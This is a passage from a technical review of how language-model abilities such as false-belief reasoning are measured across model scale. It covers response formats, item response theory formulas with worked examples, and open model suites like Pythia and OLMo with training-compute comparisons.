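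Some researchers retested models with letter analogy problems that used a rearranged alphabet, and the models did poorly. As *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) recounts, Webb and colleagues replied that the problems required counting, so failure did not show a lack of analogical ability. People may not notice that they need to count, especially if they can look back at the rearranged alphabet while they work. The reply is reasonable, but a control that required the same counting and no analogy would strengthen it.

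### Larger and post-trained models

In newer models, prompting for an answer sometimes works better than comparing probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 base and post-trained models with up to 405 billion parameters on grammar. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences gave higher accuracy than prompting in models below 70 billion parameters, but prompting was more accurate from 70 billion upwards.

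The two methods also disagreed about which items a model got right, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If prompting only added noise to the knowledge that probabilities measure, the methods should agree in models that can follow the prompt. Song and colleagues conclude that models use partly different knowledge to answer questions about language and to produce it. A curve based on questions and a curve based on probabilities may therefore measure two different abilities.

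A score based on probabilities also depends on how likely the model is to write the text being scored. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 post-trained models on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the natural reply is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", with the stress on the last word. Every model beat chance when he compared the probabilities of two such sentences. Small models did badly when he asked them to choose between the sentences, but the largest Gemma 4 model reached 95.3% this way, far above its score from probabilities.

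Pasternak suspected that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, which would make the probabilities of both sentences unreliable. He tested this by replacing the capitals and italics with random strings of symbols, which are even less natural. As he had predicted, scores based on the sentences' probabilities fell further than scores based on asking the model to choose between them. Yes-or-no questions about one sentence at a time gave the lowest scores throughout.

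Post-training can also lower scores based on probabilities. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six model families on grammar in 101 languages. In the largest Gemma 4 model, post-training reduced probability-based accuracy from 85.6% to 76.1%, but reduced accuracy on direct questions only from 84.4% to 82.3%. Direct questions gave higher accuracy after post-training because probability-based accuracy had fallen further.

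The same study shows that a small gap can have either of two causes. In the languages with the most text online, the gap for post-trained Gemma 3 models fell from 22.8 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 3.8 at 27 billion. In languages with hardly any text online, it stayed between about 3 and 5 points, because the models had learned too little grammar for a difficult format to lower their scores much.

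Chen and Jumelet switched off long reasoning in the models that offer it. When models do reason first, the effect of format seems to vary by subject. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a loss of 3 percentage points on commonsense questions in all twelve fine-tuned versions of a model. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer, they found a gain of 1.7 points instead and withdrew the claim. On logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

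### Formats for social tasks

These comparisons cover language, general reasoning and commonsense, but none applies Hu and Frank's design to false-belief stories. Common social tests do include the demands that caused problems in other areas. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), the model reads a story, a question and two answers labelled "a" and "b", and the researcher compares the probabilities of the two letters. This avoids having to mark written answers, but the model still has to connect each letter with an answer. A small model that would correctly complete "Sean thinks the book is in the" could therefore score at chance on this test.

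It can also be unclear whether a requirement is a task demand or part of the ability. *Jev-ToM* (2026) separates questions about what somebody believes from questions about what that person will do as a result, and treats the second step as a task demand. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Saxena and colleagues tested was nearly perfect on the first kind of question and poor on the second. A researcher who defines theory of mind as the capacity to attribute beliefs would conclude that the model has it but struggles with a task demand, while one who thinks the point of attributing beliefs is to predict behaviour would conclude that the model lacks much of the ability. Researchers should therefore define the ability before choosing the response format.

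### When an easier format gives too much credit

Roni Katzir, a linguist whom Hu and Levy discuss, rejects the idea that a format can mask what a model knows. He argues that a model's errors reveal its competence because, unlike people, who can correct slips when given more time, a model computes the same probabilities however long it has. Hu and Levy answer that the information may be present in the model's probabilities even if the model can't use it to answer a question. Their answer supports claims about what a model has learned but not about what it can do, and emergence claims often conflate the two.

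A high score in an easy format also needs checking. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that the argument about task demands "cuts both ways", since a model can reach high accuracy through shallow shortcuts. The answer options are one source of shortcuts, and Hu and Frank acknowledge that options can differ in how common their words are. They also cite a study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that this was because its wrong options were deliberately difficult. The wrong options a test designer selects can therefore make choosing an answer harder than writing one, even though choosing is supposed to be easier.

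### A rule for choosing and reporting formats

A study of scale should use the same main format for every model size, and the smallest model must be able to follow it. For false-belief stories, the researcher should give the model an unfinished sentence and measure the probabilities of the two locations, in both the false-belief and the true-belief version. The researcher should then give every model the same stories as questions with numbered options, presented in both orders, and collect written answers to at least a sample. The written answers show whether a model uses the knowledge that the probabilities suggest it has.

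The numbered format needs a control question that doesn't involve beliefs, such as which of two objects the story mentions. If a model scores at chance on this control, its belief score in that format can't be interpreted and should not count as a failure. If belief scores and control scores jump at the same model size, but scores on the unfinished sentences do not, the models have probably learned to follow the format. A jump in belief scores among models that had already mastered the control is much better evidence of a new ability.

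Reports should give the exact wording, the options, the score expected from guessing, whether the model was post-trained, and whether it reasoned before answering. If a model family includes both base and post-trained versions, researchers should plot them separately.

A company that wants to know whether a product is safe should instead test the model in the format its users will see, and count any failure there, whatever its cause. Hu, Sosa and Ullman accept much stricter tests for a model that could cause its users emotional or physical harm.

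## Estimating ability with item response theory

Two tests with the same format and scoring rule can produce different scaling curves if one has harder questions. Small models will score near zero on a false-belief test with long, intricate stories, but most of them will pass one with simple stories. Psychologists developed item response theory, a family of statistical models, to handle this problem in tests for people. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same table of answers. Researchers now apply it to language models, treating each one as a test-taker.

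### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model. Each test-taker has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.88 when it is two units higher. The log odds of a right answer are θ − b, so each extra unit of ability adds 1 to the log odds on every item.

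The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination measures how sharply the chance of passing an item changes with ability near the item's difficulty. When discrimination (a) is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below it passes 12% of the time. When a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that discrimination varied about tenfold among the items within each of eight safety benchmarks, and that the data from each benchmark ruled out equal discrimination across its items.

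In the one-parameter version, models that answer the same items get the same ability estimate if they get the same number right. In the two-parameter version, a right answer counts for more on an item with high discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "capability" should mean in AI testing, points out that two models with equal accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. Researchers who plot ability should plot accuracy too, so readers can see how much the weighting changed the results.

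### How item difficulty can create a jump

Five hypothetical language models of increasing size have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so ability grows by the same amount at each step. They take two tests of 40 items, all with a discrimination of 2. Every item in the first test has a difficulty of 1. The second test has eight items at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Ability | Accuracy, all items at difficulty 1 | Accuracy, difficulties from −2 to 2 | Standard error of ability, all items at difficulty 1 | Standard error of ability, difficulties from −2 to 2 |
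|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

On the first test, the three smallest models do badly, and accuracy then rises by 38 percentage points at each of the last two steps. On the second, accuracy rises by 17 to 20 points at every step. The items alone make the same growth in ability look sudden on the first test and gradual on the second.

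The last two columns show how precisely each test measures ability if the researcher already knows the item parameters. Each item contributes a²P(1 − P) to the test's information, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. Items are most informative when their difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. The first test provides almost no information about the smallest model, which would score zero about nine times in ten. The next model would score zero about half the time. No statistical method can tell two models apart if both fail every item, so the test needs items that the smallest models sometimes pass.

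False-belief stories written to one template probably have similar difficulties, which makes a jump more likely. Researchers can add harder items by nesting beliefs. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), the average accuracy of four frontier models fell from 73.5% on questions about one character's belief to 20.0% on beliefs nested four deep. Accuracy was slightly higher at five levels (21.9%), perhaps because the right answer was often a location from early in the story, which a model could name without following the beliefs. The number of levels is only a rough guide to difficulty, so researchers still need to estimate difficulty from the answers.

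### Guessing and partial marks

A model can get a two-option question right by guessing. The three-parameter version allows for this with a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With two options, the guessing floor c is 0.5, and accuracy on the first test in the example becomes 0.50, 0.51, 0.56, 0.75 and 0.94. On the second test it becomes 0.56, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. According to *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), the slope of the curve at the item's difficulty is a(1 − c)/4, so a floor of 0.5 halves the slope. The item also provides a third as much information at that point as one that can't be guessed.

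Researchers can estimate the guessing parameter c for each item, but this takes many weak test-takers, so for two-option items it is usually safer to set c to 0.5. An unusually high estimate can be a sign of contamination. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a more elaborate version of the model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found one science question with an exceptionally high c. The question's text was available online, so the language models may have seen it in training.

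A guessing floor of 0.5 does not suit false-belief items if a small model has a fixed preference instead of guessing. A model that always names the object's real location scores 0% on these items. The floor implies at least a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, so the 0% would have to be bad luck.

Other versions handle answers with several possible marks. Take the earlier rubric for the cat story, which gives a second mark for a correct reason. The graded response model uses one curve for the probability of getting at least one mark and another for the probability of getting two:

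P(at least k marks) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

If a = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of at least one mark and a 27% chance of two. The difference, 46%, is its chance of exactly one mark, and its chance of no marks is 27%.

The partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, compares each mark with the one just below it:

log [P(k marks) / P(k − 1 marks)] = θ − d_k

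With d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 2, the same model would have a 21% chance of no marks, 58% of one and 21% of two. The partial credit model extends the Rasch model, while the graded response model lets items differ in discrimination. With either one, a small model that names the basket but can't explain why gets partial credit, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that the two marks are equally hard to earn.

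### Fitting the formulas to language models

The data are a table with a row for each language model and a column for each item. Fitting an item response model means finding the abilities and item parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found the best abilities for the current item parameters, then the best item parameters for those abilities, and repeated both steps until the values settled. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* instead assumed that abilities follow a normal distribution and averaged over it when estimating the item parameters.

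The ability and difficulty estimates have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every discrimination. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting the tested models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 0 then means average for that set of models, and the level it represents can change if the researcher adds models and refits.

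The logistic curve is also the researcher's choice. If a researcher stretched the upper part of the ability scale and changed the item curves to match, the new curves would fit the answers equally well. A gentle bend in a chart of ability against model size therefore cannot prove that progress sped up. The evidence is stronger if the bend is sharp and also appears on other reasonable scales.

If a model fails every item, its best-fitting ability is minus infinity. Researchers avoid this by adding a prior, an assumption that extreme abilities are unlikely, but the prior then determines much of the estimate. Two small models that both score zero will get similar ability estimates even if one is much closer to passing. Items have the same problem. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) notes that items no model answers correctly all get the same maximum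 difficulty, so they can't separate a new, stronger model from its rivals.

Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers gives much more information per model. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) simulated both methods with 100 items. In the one-parameter version, probabilities from two models were enough to recover the items' difficulties almost perfectly, whereas right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 models. The simulated probabilities followed the logistic curve with very little noise, so the estimates will be less accurate with real data.

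Mixing probabilities with right-or-wrong answers can distort a chart of ability against model size, just as it can with raw scores. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question has an average probability of 0.6 but an accuracy of 100%. Takayama and Shimizu combined the two kinds of data on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. For the 22 models with both, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates.

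### Logistic regression is a close relative

Studies of false-belief tasks mostly use regression, but the mathematics is nearly the same. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) writes the Rasch model as a sum of a model effect and an item's easiness, which is its difficulty with the sign reversed:

log odds of a right answer = ability of the model + easiness of the item

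A logistic mixed-effects regression has the same form. It usually replaces some of the separate abilities and difficulties with measured features:

log odds of a right answer = constant + effect of size + effects of belief state and knowledge cue + adjustment for model family + adjustment for scenario

The last two terms are random intercepts. The regression estimates one for each family and each scenario, assuming they are normally distributed. If the regression has a random intercept for every language model and every item, and no measured features, it is a Rasch model with normally distributed abilities and difficulties.

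The replacements affect what a study can find. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* fitted a regression to 17 models' answers to the 192 passages by Trott, Jones and colleagues. The regression included model size, type of training, belief state, knowledge cue and their interactions, with a random intercept for each version of a model family. It had no intercept for each of the 12 scenarios, so it treated the 16 passages about Sean's book, for example, as unrelated. Its uncertainty intervals are therefore likely to be too narrow for conclusions about false-belief stories in general.

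The regression also assumed that log odds change linearly with the number of parameters, so it could show that larger models do better but not that performance jumps at a certain size. To look for a jump, researchers should estimate each language model's ability separately and plot the estimates against size.

### Whether one ability is enough

These formulas assume that a single number can describe each language model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) states that this assumption "never quite holds in practice", since other abilities and even settings such as the randomness of a model's answers affect the results. How far the data depart from the assumption is therefore more important than whether they depart from it at all.

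Takayama and Shimizu checked whether one ability could summarize MMLU results by calculating how much of the variation in answers a single pattern could explain. On high school psychology questions, the leading pattern explained 64% of the variation and was almost 13 times as strong as the next. On abstract algebra, the leading pattern explained 26% and was 1.7 times as strong as the next. One ability therefore summarizes the psychology results reasonably well but the algebra results poorly.

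The developer of a model family can also affect the estimates. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average probability for questions about government and politics, models derived from Mistral, a family of open models, formed a separate band. Models with similar averages had different estimated abilities because they did well on different questions. In a comparison of a few families, such a difference could be mistaken for an effect of size.

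A researcher can estimate separate abilities from the false-belief, true-belief and false-photograph items of a false-belief test and check how strongly they correlate. A high correlation across models of very different sizes is weak evidence that they are the same ability, because almost every ability improves with size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly in children aged 3 to 12 because both increase with age. The comparison is more informative among models of similar size.

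### Sixteen versions of one story

Item response theory also assumes local independence, which means that once the researcher knows a model's ability, the model's answer to one item does not help predict its answer to another. The chance of getting both right is then the product of the two separate chances. Versions of the same story, such as the 16 versions of the wine story, are likely to break this assumption.

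The loss of evidence can be large. If a model's results on two versions of a story correlate at 0.3, the 192 passages measure its average accuracy only about as precisely as 35 unrelated passages would:

192 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) ≈ 35

Yen's Q3 is a common check. For each item, the researcher subtracts the predicted probability from every test-taker's score, then correlates the differences for one item with those for another. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) flagged pairs of physics questions with a Q3 above 0.20 or below −0.20. One pair reached 0.51 because the second question built on the first.

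That cutoff is too low for studies with few language models. With 17 models, about four in ten pairs of unrelated items would exceed it by chance, and with 41 models about two in ten would. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which had a sample of 48, set the cutoff by simulation. It generated data from its fitted formula, in which local independence holds exactly, and flagged only pairs with a larger Q3 than 95% of the simulated ones.

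If a test contains groups of related items, a testlet model can account for them. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) describes testlet models as adding a random effect for the interaction between a test-taker and a group of items. For false-belief stories, this would be an adjustment for each combination of language model and scenario:

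log odds of a right answer = ability + easiness of the item + adjustment for this model on this scenario

With the adjustment, a model's unusually poor results on all the wine stories don't count as 16 separate signs of low ability. The adjustment can also show whether a jump comes from one or two scenarios that models suddenly start to get right.

### Too few separate test-takers

A test for people can draw on thousands of independent participants. Language models are fewer and more alike, since models in a family share most of their training data and design, and checkpoints from one training run are even more similar. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often don't meet the conditions psychologists developed these methods for. Takayama and Shimizu report that, in those simulations, the estimates were less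 reliable when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

Asking one model the same question a thousand times measures that model's chance of success more precisely but does not add a test-taker. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. This calculation assumes that the models are independent. Adding ten checkpoints from a single run will improve the estimates much less than adding ten unrelated models.

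Fitting the two-parameter version to 41 models and 192 items would require estimating 384 item parameters. The one-parameter version halves that number, and Truong and colleagues mainly used it for an analysis with only 12 models. A researcher could reduce the number further by predicting each passage's difficulty from its belief state, knowledge cue and scenario, as in a regression.

Estimating item difficulties from models outside the study also helps. When Hofmann and colleagues tested checkpoints of six models, they excluded those six and their close relatives from the 102 models used for these estimates. To calculate uncertainty, researchers can repeatedly resample whole model families instead of individual models, so that five sizes of Pythia don't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

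### When a condition gets harder as models grow

In all of these formulas, the chance of success never falls as ability rises. False-belief tests can violate this assumption, since accuracy on their true-belief items sometimes falls as models get larger. If the researcher allows only positive discriminations, the estimated discriminations of these items will shrink towards zero. The ability scores will then depend almost entirely on the false-belief items, and may rise even as accuracy on the true-belief half of the test falls. If the researcher allows negative discriminations, a wrong answer to a true-belief question will count as evidence of high ability.

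A better approach is to analyse which location the model chose instead of whether it was right. Let x be ½ for a false-belief passage and −½ for a true-belief one. For each language model, the researcher estimates a bias towards the starting location and a sensitivity to what the character saw:

log odds of choosing the start = bias + sensitivity × x + adjustment for the passage

Suppose that a small model has a bias of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, while a large one has a bias of 1 and a sensitivity of 2. On a passage with no adjustment, their accuracy would be:

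| Model | Bias | Sensitivity | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1 | 62% | 62% |
| Large | 1 | 2 | 88% | 50% |

The large model does worse on true-belief passages even though its answers depend more on what the character saw, because a growing bias towards the starting location outweighs the extra sensitivity. Sensitivity is the difference in log odds between the two versions of a story, as in the section on log probabilities, but here it is estimated from all the stories together. The bias can also differ between passages with "thinks" and passages that mention only an action. If sensitivity itself falls with size, larger models distinguish the two situations less well, and the researcher should report a decline.

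The average score can also jump when opposing trends stop cancelling out. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped the questions in several benchmarks by difficulty and scored each group with a version of the Brier score. Over a range of smaller models, the trends for easy and hard questions roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. It rose sharply once larger models stopped getting worse on the easy questions. A single ability score would hide this pattern, so researchers should plot each condition and each difficulty group against model size before fitting anything.

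### What the method has shown about language models

The largest study of training stages suggests that ability often grows smoothly even when accuracy does not. Truong and colleagues used 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks to analyse 6,612 checkpoints of models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained. Estimated ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. They fitted this trend only to the final checkpoint of each model size, and the largest model had 1 billion parameters, so the result may not hold at larger scales.

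They also estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict the curve for the harder half. The predictions were generally close. In another test, abilities estimated from an easy set of science questions predicted the curve for a hard set. This method is useful for testing claims of emergence. If ability on easy false-belief stories predicts when models start passing hard ones, passing the hard ones is no reason to believe that a new ability has appeared. The method requires some existing models' answers to the hard items, because researchers need them to estimate how difficult those items are.

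The method worked poorly on three benchmarks, and Truong and colleagues attribute this to items that were too alike. Item difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.55 on the hard science questions.

Ability scores can also keep rising after accuracy has levelled off. Hofmann and colleagues estimated ability at 61 to 94 checkpoints for each of six models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, picks each question to suit the model's estimated ability, so a weak early checkpoint gets easy questions and a later one gets hard ones. During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on a random set of 500 commonsense questions only fluctuated, while estimated ability kept rising.

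With 50 questions per benchmark, ranking models by accuracy on random questions put them an average of 15.2 places from their rank on a related benchmark. Estimating ability from random questions reduced this to 11.1, and Fluid Benchmarking, which also chooses questions to suit the model, reduced it to 8.8. Choosing questions this way had a bigger effect on random fluctuation between checkpoints, which fell from 19.1 to 15.7 with ability estimates alone and to 6.5 with Fluid Benchmarking. Less fluctuation makes it easier to distinguish a real jump from noise.

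*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks, treating each one as a single item. The data were 1,324 average scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. In three families of Llama models, ten times as much training computation added between about 0.3 and 0.5 to estimated capability. Each family had only four models, so a straight line could easily have missed a jump.

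Ho and colleagues also searched for points where progress over time had sped up. They found that the best models' capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But when they ran the same search on simulated data with no change in speed, it falsely detected a change 38% of the time on average. Researchers who convert scores into abilities therefore still need a sound test of whether a curve bends.

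### Few uses on social tests

No published study seems to have fitted an item response model to false-belief, emotion or persuasion items across a range of model sizes. The closest case is SocialIQA, the test about everyday social situations, which is one of Truong and colleagues' ten benchmarks. Their method predicted which training data would give the best 1-billion-parameter model on SocialIQA more reliably than the alternatives. This result makes the method useful for comparing training data, but it doesn't show what ability the questions measure.

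Some social tests use other methods from psychology but don't estimate item difficulty from models' answers. For *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had experts define 34 aspects of social intelligence and wrote 137 items, which each went through several rounds of review. The test-taker ranks three possible responses to a situation and gets a mark only if the whole order is right, although rankings could be scored with partial credit. Five language models and 14 people took the test, too few to estimate each item's difficulty well.

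*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way around this shortage. It rates each question's demands on several scales, including one for modelling other minds, before looking at models' results. It then fits a curve of success against demand for each model and defines the model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A researcher could rate false-belief stories in the same way, by their number of characters, moves and nested beliefs. Fitting a model's curve would then require only that model's answers, although the ratings would still have to match how difficult the stories are for language models.

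## Choosing model families and training checkpoints

To plot an ability against scale, researchers need models whose scale is known, as well as good items and scoring. Commercial models such as the ones Kosinski tested are poorly suited to this because, as Trott and colleagues point out, most companies disclose neither a model's size nor the number of tokens it was trained on.

Publishing these figures would not solve the problem, since a company's larger model is usually also its newer one, with different data and post-training. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. Several research groups have trained such families, called suites, and released them with their training data and checkpoints. Researchers can use a suite to compare models of different sizes after the same number of training tokens, or to track how one model changes during training.

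### Pythia

The best-known suite is Pythia, from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) write that a scientific suite should have models and data that anyone can download, checkpoints that each correspond to a known stretch of text, and a consistent design across a wide range of sizes. None of the six earlier families they checked, including GPT-3 and BLOOM, met all these conditions. GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints of the six, with 30 per model.

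Pythia originally had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI later added models with 14 and 31 million. All of them read the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. At each training step, a model reads 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and then adjusts its parameters. A full run has 143,000 steps:

143,000 × 2,097,152 ≈ 300 billion tokens

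Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training began, then one at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. They also trained a second copy of each of the eight original models on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, so researchers can check whether a result depends on repeated text.

A case study in the Pythia paper shows why it is useful to have checkpoints from models of several sizes. From about step 65,000, the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data. The smaller models mostly never did. Researchers needed the checkpoints to see when this change happened, and the range of models to see that it depended on size.

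Because the data are public, researchers can also change them. Biderman and colleagues retrained some models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of the training text, which reduced gender bias on the test they targeted. Someone studying theory of mind could do the same with sentences about what people think or believe. The Pile dates from 2020, before Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote their false-belief passages, so no Pythia model can have been trained on them.

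The models differ in a few ways besides size. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, is about eight times higher for the 70-million-parameter model than for the largest. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter model (16 versus 24), so a kink in the curve at 1 billion might come from the model's shape.

A model's size can be counted with or without its embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The 70-million-parameter model has only 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. The largest of the eight original models is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total parameters, but about 600 times without embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses. A steep rise among the smallest models will look gentler when plotted against that count.

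### Training the same model again

The result of a training run depends partly on its random seed, the number that determines its random choices. To measure this effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters nine more times each. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size, with 154 checkpoints per run. According to the PolyPythias paper, each new seed changed both the starting parameters and the way documents were shuffled into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, instead describes these runs as reading the same data in the same order.

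Average accuracy was similar across most runs, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter models went wrong during training and finished with unusually low scores. If a researcher had used one of those two alongside normal runs at neighbouring sizes, an ability would have seemed to disappear at 410 million parameters and then return. Even among normal runs, agreement on individual questions ended only about halfway between chance and perfect. Results for particular items in a single run are therefore weak evidence about models of that size in general.

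The number of seeds a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for their 1-billion-parameter models. At 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gap should reach about 5.7 points before a researcher takes it seriously. With three runs of each model, this threshold falls to 3.3 points, and with ten runs it falls to 1.8.

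Above 1 billion parameters, researchers can rarely compare runs of the same model with different random seeds. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training a 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, so anyone is unlikely to repeat it ten times. Researchers can instead use a second model family of similar size and training. Trott has found that seeds of larger models agree with each other more and converge earlier, which would make a single large run more representative. However, PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, and the two failed runs occurred at that size.

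### OLMo and the other suites

The Allen Institute for AI develops the OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on more than ten times as much text as Pythia. The institute has published the data, the code and thousands of checkpoints.

OLMo 2 isolates the effect of size less cleanly than Pythia because its larger models also trained on more text. In the main pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, the 13-billion model on 5 trillion and the 32-billion model on about 6.1 trillion. The dataset contains only 3.9 trillion tokens, so the two larger models must have trained on some of it more than once. Each training step covers 4.2 million tokens for the 7-billion model and 8.4 million for the larger two. Researchers should therefore match checkpoints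 by training tokens rather than step number, because at the same step the larger models have trained on twice as much text.

The successor, Olmo 3, comes in only two sizes, too few to plot a curve of ability against model size. Its strength is that the release includes the data and every checkpoint from each stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as other recent families that also publish their data.

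| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Runs per size | Open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion (10 sizes) | 300 billion | 154 per model | 1 | Yes |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million (5 sizes) | 300 billion | 154 per run | 10, including the original | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 3.9 to 6.1 trillion | Thousands in all | 1 | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Up to 5.9 trillion | All released | 1 | Yes |
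| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion (14 sizes) | 100 per parameter, up to 100 billion | More than 30,000 in all | 3 for each of 25 data collections | Yes |

DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues' suite, is the best choice for testing whether a result depends on the training text. Its repeat runs with different random seeds are complete only at 1 billion parameters. For smaller models, they stopped after a quarter of the planned computation.

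Two older suites have narrower uses. LLM360's Amber and Crystal both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.3 and 1.4 trillion tokens, but Crystal's training data contained much more computer code. Comparing them could show whether a model learns more about beliefs from ordinary prose than from code. Cerebras-GPT has seven sizes from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model is about 117 times the size of the smallest, so it was also trained on about 117 times as much text. If only the larger models pass a test, researchers can't tell whether model size or the amount of training text made the difference. DataDecide's finished models have the same limitation, since they were all trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

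### How much computation each model received

The usual estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Predicting a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For the largest Pythia model and the OLMo 2 model closest to it in size, this gives

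Pythia 12B: 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations

OLMo 2 13B: 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 3.9 × 10²³ operations

The two models are almost the same size, but OLMo 2 13B received about 18 times as much computation.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 300 | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 25 | 2.2 × 10²² |
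| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 560 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 380 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.1 trillion | 190 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

These figures use rounded sizes and cover only the main pretraining stage. Walsh and colleagues' estimates are somewhat higher, partly because they include a later stage.

A Pythia model may fail a test because it had too little training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports that Pythia stayed at chance on false-belief passages at every size tested. OLMo 2's 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did improve, so testing only Pythia could have wrongly suggested that 12 billion parameters are too few.

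The table also shows why training compute alone is a poor choice for the horizontal axis. Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 1B used about the same amount of compute in training, although Pythia has twelve times as many parameters and OLMo was trained on thirteen times as much text. Neither did well on the false-belief passages, possibly for different reasons. Researchers should plot parameters and training tokens separately.

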